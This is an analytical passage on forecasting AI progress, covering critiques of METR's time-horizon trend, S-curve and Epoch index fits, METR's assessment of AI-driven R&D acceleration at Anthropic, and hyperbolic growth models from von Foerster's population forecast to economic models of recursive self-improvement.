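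Despite these problems, the trend is more certain than its latest points. If every task took half as long as METR believes, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none of the variations tested changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

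An error that grows with task length, however, distorts the trend. Because recent systems have longer horizons than old ones, overestimating the length of only the longest tasks makes progress look faster than it was. METR's tests indicate that this error exists but don't show how large it is.

### Does every doubling represent the same improvement?

A straight line on METR's chart shows that the time horizon has grown exponentially. To conclude that ability has too, we must assume that equal distances on the chart represent equal gains in ability.

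Nguyen and Fithian checked this with item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together from the students' answers. In this case, the students are AI systems and the questions are tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Nguyen and Fithian let the rate of increase vary, which is how they found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

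Suppose, for example, that a system passes 52% of two-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks, with a steady decline in between on a logarithmic scale. Its 50% horizon is about 8 minutes. If another system's success rate is two percentage points higher at every length, its horizon is 30 minutes, nearly four times as long.

Much of the historical trend falls within this range. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and most of that increase was below 30 minutes. The chart may therefore exaggerate how much AI systems improved in those two years compared with the years before and after.

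Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the simpler method on all 12 of their measures. The gain came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For tasks longer than 30 minutes, difficulty again rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time humans take, so the recent part of the trend is less affected.

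They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. Neither their method nor METR's uses release dates to calculate a horizon, so the calculation doesn't assume the straight line. When they plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the axis, the points nearly coincided with METR's. They think METR's simpler curve may have been measuring general ability at these tasks, and that the conversion into human minutes is the less reliable part.

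They also warn that longer tasks may not behave like the present ones. Somewhere beyond 30 hours, difficulty could flatten again or rise much more steeply, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect either change. If difficulty flattened among TH2's longest tasks, a modest improvement in AI systems would look like a burst of progress.

Gregory Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same difference in capability, the way one degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. On that view, nobody can say whether capability is growing exponentially, only whether some measured quantity related to it is. The time horizon can still be useful for forecasting. A company that wants to know when AI will complete three-day programming tasks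 needs a forecast of task length in days, whether or not the last doubling was easier than the one before.

### Half the attempts, on tidy tasks

METR's chart drew its widest attention in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He argued that generative AI's main weakness is unreliability, which a chart of 50% success doesn't address, and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. A year earlier, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticised the design of the tasks.

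METR responds to this kind of criticism on its methodology page. It says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and that a few faulty ones could ruin the result. It also finds that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability.

The second answer concerns the speed of growth, while Marcus is mainly concerned with the level. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If its logistic curve held at higher success rates, its 95% horizon would be about two minutes and its 99% horizon about seven seconds. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because the curve fits poorly where success is almost certain, but they show how much shorter the horizon may be when a task must be done reliably. The measured 50% and 80% horizons haven't always risen together. When Opus 4.5 set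 its record at 50%, its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was no better than that of older models. The 80% horizon rose later, and Naam gives it as four hours for Mythos Preview.

A system with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length tends to pass some of them every time and fail others every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across systems. In 83% of cases, a system's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result, compared with about 60% if each attempt had been independent. Someone who knows which tasks a system handles well can therefore get much better than 50% reliability, but the time horizon doesn't help identify those tasks.

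Marcus also complains that the chart doesn't show what caused the improvement. He thinks much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, rather than from larger models. People use the systems with those tools, so this doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it makes the trend harder to extend because a forecaster can't tell which source of progress has to continue.

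Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is harsher, arguing that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His first reason is that the tasks are artificial, and much of his evidence comes from METR's own paper, which lists how its tasks differ from real work. A program has to be able to score the tasks, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or judgment. None involves working with or competing against other agents, and few penalize a single mistake.

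METR accepts most of this. It says on its page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate jobs, that the systems it tested did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of scoring it automatically. Its two-hour tasks are comparable to what a new employee or freelancer without prior knowledge of the project could do in two hours. In other fields METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The time a task takes humans is also less informative in some fields. In METR's tests of video understanding, it was only weakly related to whether AI systems succeeded.

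Results from real work also point to shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates a 46% success rate in October on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks.

In its November update, METR tested AI systems' judgment directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, AI systems designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, the systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning may explain these weak results, since it works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but said a fuller picture would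 need much more work.

Two tasks are too few to establish how quickly judgment is improving, but they show that a system can have a very long time horizon on checkable work and still fail at something a researcher does routinely. Choosing what to work on may therefore delay the automation of research even while the time horizon keeps doubling.

Witkin's second reason is that METR timed what he describes as a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR typically has about four attempts per task, and most of its testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It presents their background as evidence of skill, and says that its times are, if anything, too long compared with those of experts who already know the job. This addresses the testers' competence but not the small size of the sample.

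The sample casts serious doubt on what a 12-hour horizon means, but less on the doubling time. METR averages only the successful attempts, although people who gave up would probably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changes how fast they double. The doubling time would be wrong, however, if METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. Those tasks would then take a typical professional longer than METR estimated, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not check this with the public data and has asked METR for the records.

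## Is AI progress levelling off, holding steady or speeding up?

People who accept METR's measurements still disagree about what will happen next. If the 50% time horizon doubles every seven months, it will take 23 months to grow from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work. It will take only 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the latest rate that Kinniment and colleagues found. If progress is about to level off, AI systems may never reach 160 hours.

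### An S-curve that peaked in 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make a statistical case for a plateau in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to the 50% horizons of 15 systems that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, which implies that the horizon was already gaining fewer minutes each month when GPT-5 came out that August.

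METR had also tried an S-curve, and its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs by minimizing squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons. Fitting in raw units gives the largest values most of the weight, as in the invented nine-point example. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, so it typically missed by about five minutes. That is 4% of GPT-5's horizon but almost as long as GPT-4's. Putting GPT-4's horizon at half a minute instead of the measured 5.4 would add less than 2 to the mean squared error. The fit therefore depends mostly on systems released since late 2024, whose horizons rose by a fairly steady number of minutes per month.

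Ge and colleagues don't report the ceiling of their fitted logistic curve, but it can be estimated because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August, so the curve was probably at 100 to 115 minutes at its inflection point in early June. The ceiling would then be about 200 to 230 minutes, or less than four hours.

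METR's measurements soon passed that level. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released within days of the last system in the fit, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's interval for that estimate is very wide, but even its lower bound of five hours is above the ceiling. The fit shows the bias that Sandberg and colleagues described, in which an S-curve fitted too early puts the inflection point close to the present.

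### Multiplying S-curves together

Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two components. One is the base ability that a system gets from its initial training, and the other is reasoning, which developers began training for explicitly with OpenAI's o1. In their equation,

horizon = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r),

b and r are S-curves that depend on the release date, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and r counts only for systems that reason. The components multiply because reasoning adds little to a weak base model. In this account, base ability grew exponentially until larger models became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the total growing.

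They support the idea with a theorem about the product of k S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. Well before its inflection point, each S-curve is nearly exponential, so the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. To see what happens later, note that the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve is proportional to the share of its ceiling that remains, and that the growth rates of multiplied quantities add up. If each curve f has a ceiling of 1 and an initial growth rate of 1, then

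growth rate of the product = (1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂) + … + (1 − f_k).

With three components that flatten at well-separated times, the growth rate of their product starts close to 3, then falls to about 2 after the first flattens, 1 after the second and 0 after the third. The product keeps growing roughly exponentially, though more and more slowly, until the last component flattens. On a logarithmic chart, its curve bends gently, and a forecaster with a short, noisy record could easily mistake it for a straight line.

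METR's time horizon has grown faster since 2024, whereas under the theorem, growth from a fixed set of components can only slow down. The fitted equation can account for the faster growth because its reasoning component contributes nothing until the first reasoning system appears, then adds growth of its own. But any new training method could add another component in the same way and postpone the plateau.

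The fitted inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Measurements have since shown that both projections were too low. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 50 minutes gives about four hours for July 2026, a third of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. In November METR published a doubling time of 3.6 months, which doesn't suggest a slowdown either.

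Ge and colleagues compared versions of their model by how closely each matched the measured horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error (minutes squared) | What the researchers fitted it to |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | Horizons in minutes |
| Two components, both S-curves | 204 | Passes and failures on tasks |
| METR's exponential | 340 | Logarithms of horizons |
| Two components, flexible curves (splines) | 512 | Passes and failures on tasks |
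| Two components, both exponentials | 2,875 | Passes and failures on tasks |

Ge and colleagues take the second row's advantage over the last as evidence for S-curves. However, the model with two exponentials becomes METR's curve if reasoning contributes nothing, so it should be able to match METR's error, but its error is eight times as large. They fitted the model to something other than the horizons, so its error in minutes is a poor guide to whether the equation is right. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that all their tests use the same data as the fits.

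They consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible. They think the forecast depends on whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which can't be determined from a curve. Measurements from 2026 rule out their single S-curve but not this argument. A new S-curve with a higher ceiling would fit the longer record, and it would be easier to test if its proposers published the ceiling in advance.

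### A nearly straight line on Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a broader view than METR's tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

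where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. Software estimates all these numbers together from a large table of results. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough tests overlap. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 can therefore appear on one scale even if no single benchmark is informative about both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

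Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. So growth sped up once, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, and the best public models have improved at a nearly constant rate since.

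Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 8 points a year means a doubling every seven or eight months, and 14 points a year means one every 4.3 months. These are close to METR's doubling times for systems since 2019 and since 2023, respectively. The agreement is partly to be expected, because the rule was derived from the systems METR had tested.

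A straight line on this index depends partly on how Epoch constructs the scale. The formula contains only the product α(C − D). Suppose someone doubles every distance above 150, so that models and benchmarks at 160 move to 170, and halves α for those benchmarks. The formula then predicts the same scores as before for every model above 150 on every benchmark above 150. But progress of 14 points a year in that range becomes 28, so a steady trend now appears to accelerate at 150.

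Only results for a model and a benchmark on opposite sides of the boundary can show which scale is better. With α at 0.1, a model at 140 should score 12% on a benchmark of difficulty 160 under the original scale and 18% under the stretched one. Epoch has many such results, so it can average out some of the noise. But the comparison depends on the logistic formula being accurate for models that score close to zero, where a few lucky guesses or faulty questions matter most.

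Each 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so a steady rise in points means exponential growth in those odds. The ECI is good for ranking models but less reliable for comparing a ten-point gain in 2023 with one in 2026. The speed-up it shows in 2024 is still fairly believable, because METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time, also grew faster from about then.

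### What METR found inside Anthropic

Public scores leave out models that companies have built but not released. METR studied some of these while working at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal benchmark scores, training records, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

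The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier rate. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because progress gets harder and depends on growth in computing power.

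The estimates below vary with the models and methods used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the alternative analyses, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the earlier figure from the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, with new unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
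| Anthropic's earlier figure, without those models | 1.7 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The range of estimates across analysis choices is wider than the 95% interval, and its low end is almost no acceleration. This range is probably a better guide to the uncertainty, because the interval is calculated as if one set of choices were correct.

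METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A speed-up is the current rate divided by the earlier one, so underestimating the earlier rate exaggerates the speed-up. A company that now gains 19 points a year has sped up 1.9 times if it used to gain 10, but only 1.4 times if it used to gain nearly 14. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company can speed up this way without the best available AI improving any faster.

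In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the released models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He argues that this view is untenable once internal models are included. If he is right, METR's finding is compatible with the steady growth of Epoch's index, which covers models that outsiders can test. But the evidence for acceleration then depends heavily on a few recent models whose scores only Anthropic and METR have seen.

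*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures' analysis of the Mythos jump, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimizes its models more for its internal benchmarks than for the tests Epoch uses, which would inflate the company's own index. It also suggests that Mythos may have been an unusually large model, in which case the jump could be temporary and later models would return to a slower pace.

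### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but describes this estimate as very uncertain. If the guess is right, AI alone would make progress in October 2026 about 1.7 times as fast as it was before October 2025. METR thinks other causes played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

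AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

Staff reported much larger gains for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the estimate from a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

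Anthropic's figures for code output need the same caution. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, calculated that coding assistants have more than doubled a researcher's output if the new code is as good as the old, though others at METR disagree with him.

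Such large figures could fit with a much smaller overall speed-up. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, a job that used to take 16 days will take nine, with eight days for everything else and one for coding. Output then rises by a factor of about 1.8, and even infinitely fast coding could only double it.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. But companies also use computing power to run experiments, and they can hire more people or buy more data. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, although their analysis doesn't show how much came from AI.

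The two explanations overlap. Suppose AI writes code for twice as many experiments, and the company buys the chips to run them. The extra experiments needed both AI and the chips, so there's no single correct way to divide the credit. For a forecast, it matters more whether the company can keep increasing both. A speed-up that depends on spending will fade if spending stops accelerating, even if AI keeps getting better at research.

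Revenue has helped to pay for this growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd attributes the faster growth to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

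When quantities grow exponentially at different rates, their total grows faster each year, even though each quantity's own growth rate stays constant. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

### The missing evidence

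METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it accepts that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret some of the data.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

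Small differences in the estimated speed-up from AI can have practical consequences. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version called an overall speed-up of more than twofold plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The estimate is too uncertain to distinguish a speed-up of 1.9 from one of 2.1.

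METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. AECI covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident in this conclusion.

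### What if computing power grows more slowly?

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker examine computing power as a possible bottleneck. They observe that computing power and the time horizon both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. They assume that better algorithms depend on computing power, because researchers need it for experiments. In their model, the horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of computing power.

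For example, suppose that computing power quadruples every year while the horizon doubles every four months. If computing power then slows to doubling every year, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale halves, so the horizon takes eight months to double. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projections of its own computing power and find that AI could reach a one-month horizon at 80% success seven years later than the straight line implies.

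METR's findings at Anthropic are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this model, because progress sped up without faster growth in training computing power. Faster growth in computing power for experiments could explain the speedup. If it doesn't, AI may be replacing some of the human work that used to limit research, a feedback excluded by the model's assumptions. If that feedback is strong, a slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay progress by less than seven years.

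### Slower progress on real research tasks?

Naam objects that all these measures come from benchmarks. OpenAI has published success rates by task length for research work inside the company, and with Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind released a similar chart covering a single period. From these figures, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

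Naam raised the OpenAI figure above the one the company reports to allow for failures the AI may not have caused, such as when researchers set ambiguous or unsolvable tasks or the AI's tools broke. He says different adjustments wouldn't change his main conclusions much.

Converting ECI scores into time horizons gives about nine hours, which is 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, which is 41 times as long as Google's. METR had expected some gap, since an expert who already knows the work can be up to ten times as fast as the people it timed. The gaps Naam finds are several times larger than that.

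The size of the gap also depends on the success rate used. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks and Naam's 16 minutes at 80% imply a horizon of very roughly two hours at 50% success. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, so the gap at 50% success is at least eightfold and may be much closer to what METR expected. However, these figures cover different models, and only one figure includes Naam's adjustment.

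A constant gap would delay the forecasts without changing the growth rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 18 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the delay will keep increasing.

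Four months is a short period, long enough for only about one doubling on the benchmark trend. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to AI, and they are likely to hand over harder and less clearly defined work as the systems improve. The success rate on two-hour tasks could therefore stay flat even while the systems get better at any particular task. Running every new model on the same set of past tasks would remove this effect. Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, so outsiders can't check whether its faster progress on benchmarks extends to its own researchers' work.

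## Can a growth model predict runaway progress?

If AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Some growth models express this idea as an equation, and for certain parameter values the equation gives a date on which progress becomes infinite. Researchers fitted such equations to population and economic output long before modern AI, and one of the dates they calculated has passed.

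### How an equation reaches infinity

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the level reached:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b).

Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of a·y^b. If b is zero, the rate is always a, and growth is exponential. If b is 1, doubling y doubles the growth rate.

To solve the equation, put everything containing y on one side:

y^(−1−b)·dy = a·dt.

Integrating from a starting level y₀ and rearranging gives

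y = (y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b).

When b is above zero, the bracket shrinks by the same amount every year. Since y is 1 divided by a power of the bracket, it goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero, at the date

t* = 1/(a·b·y₀^b) = 1/(b·g₀),

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. A quantity growing by 2% a year reaches infinity after 50 years if b is 1, and after 500 years if b is 0.1. If b is zero or negative, it never does.

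Each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. If b is 1 and the first doubling takes 10 years, the next ones take 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 20 years. Nothing physical can become infinite, so the equation has to fail before its end date, which is 20 years in this example. AI 2027, a well-known forecast scenario, also assumes shrinking doubling times for AI's time horizon.

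### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the most famous forecast of this kind in the journal *Science* in 1960. Many animal populations follow something like Verhulst's logistic curve, but people can communicate and cooperate. The three researchers therefore supposed that a larger human population would be better at overcoming natural hazards and would grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

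N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The exponent corresponds to a b of about 1, and the typical error was 7%. The end date, 2026.87, is 13 November 2026, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. The fit had an uncertainty of 5.5 years, and Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* takes the choice of day as a joke.

For the year 2000, the denominator is 26.87^0.99, or 26.0, and the formula gives 6.9 billion people. The actual population was about 6.2 billion, so the forecast was roughly 12% too high after 40 years.

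| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

The formula did well for a long time. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), it was closer to the actual population in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994.

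By then the forecast had already been wrong about the growth rate for years. The growth rate in the formula is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it has to keep rising. The actual growth rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and was below 2% by 1980, when the formula required 2.1%. Someone who compared growth rates could have seen the problem about 15 years before the population fell below the curve. It took that long because the population had started out above the curve.

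Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer quoted by Tiroler Tageszeitung, says the feedback between population and technology ended for two reasons. Population growth had accelerated mainly because fewer children died, and once child mortality was low, reducing it further could add little growth. People also began to want fewer children, about two almost everywhere. Technology kept improving, but it no longer produced more people. The economist Javier Birchenall says von Foerster's mathematics was sound, but that von Foerster mistook a temporary demographic change for a universal law. Birchenall urges the same caution about forecasts of endlessly accelerating AI.

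The data never firmly fixed the date either. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that an end date of around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,000 years. Growth became hyperbolic only around 1700, and extending the hyperbolic curve makes population infinite in 2030.

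### From population to the world economy

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the long acceleration. He assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone else can then use the invention. Technology's growth rate is then proportional to population. In poor farming societies, better technology mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer, so population grew in step with technology. Together these assumptions give a population growth rate proportional to population, which is hyperbolic growth with b equal to 1.

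Kremer also had a test that did not depend on ancient population totals. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated people in the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from those in Europe, Asia and Africa. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have had the most advanced technology when Europeans reconnected them after 1500, and the smallest should have had the least. Kremer found this order, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The test is clever, but it has only five cases, which also differed in climate, crops and animals. Kremer's full model doesn't predict growth to infinity, because he allowed for people having fewer children as they become richer.

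In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Because of the shocks, the model gives a range of dates when output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047, instead of a single date. Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods and could surge or collapse. He did not believe that output would actually become infinite.

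In a 2021 paper, William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics instead of extending a curve. He reasoned that if computers were about to cause runaway growth, productivity growth should be speeding up and information technology should account for a growing share of investment and income. Most of his tests came out negative, and the measures that were moving toward a singularity were many decades away from reaching it. His data end before generative AI became widespread, so the tests are worth repeating.

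There are good reasons to distrust the long-run fits. Researchers estimate world output in 5000 BC by multiplying a guessed population by a guessed income close to subsistence, so most of the curve's length rests on a few uncertain numbers. Yakovenko's result suggests that much of the record isn't hyperbolic. The most recent data, which are by far the best, also conflict with a hyperbolic curve, on which growth should have become faster. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and by about 3% a year in the 2010s. In Roodman's model, the slowdown could be a run of bad luck, but falling birth rates are a more convincing explanation.

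In the essay *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues that this slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity, and that AI could bring it back. Economic growth no longer adds many people, but it does produce money, which a company could spend on AI systems that do research, if AI becomes good enough.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

To examine that possibility, economists use an equation for the production of ideas, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

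dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ.

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how the pace of progress changes when more people work at once. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing exponentially. If φ is lower, the same number of researchers achieve a smaller percentage gain each year than the year before.

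Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ·L^λ·A^(φ−1). For this to stay constant, the growth in L^λ has to make up exactly for the decline in A^(φ−1). If researchers grow by n a year and technology by g, then λn = (1 − φ)g, so

g = r·n, where r = λ/(1 − φ).

Economists call r the returns to research. It can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues did this for several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Even so, r for chips was high, at about 5, because transistor density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled a little over four times. For the whole American economy, productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by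 5.15%, which gives an r of only 0.27. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but each doubling of research effort came with far more progress in chips.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) casts doubt on the economy-wide figure. Research effort and productivity rose together so steadily that 66 years of data are about as useful for separating λ from φ as three independent observations. The paper's own estimate of r was 0.25, but only on the assumption that research has some effect on productivity. The data could not rule out that Bloom's measure of research had none. Most people would make that assumption anyway, but the data barely support it.

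Other estimates vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D (2022)* lists earlier studies, many based on patents, with estimates of φ from 0.02 to 1.44 and of λ from 0.10 to 0.85.

### What if AI does the research?

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion doesn't follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

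The idea equation shows what else has to be true. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems can do everything human researchers do. With a fixed stock of computing power K, doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so L becomes A·K. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ·K^λ·A^(λ+φ).

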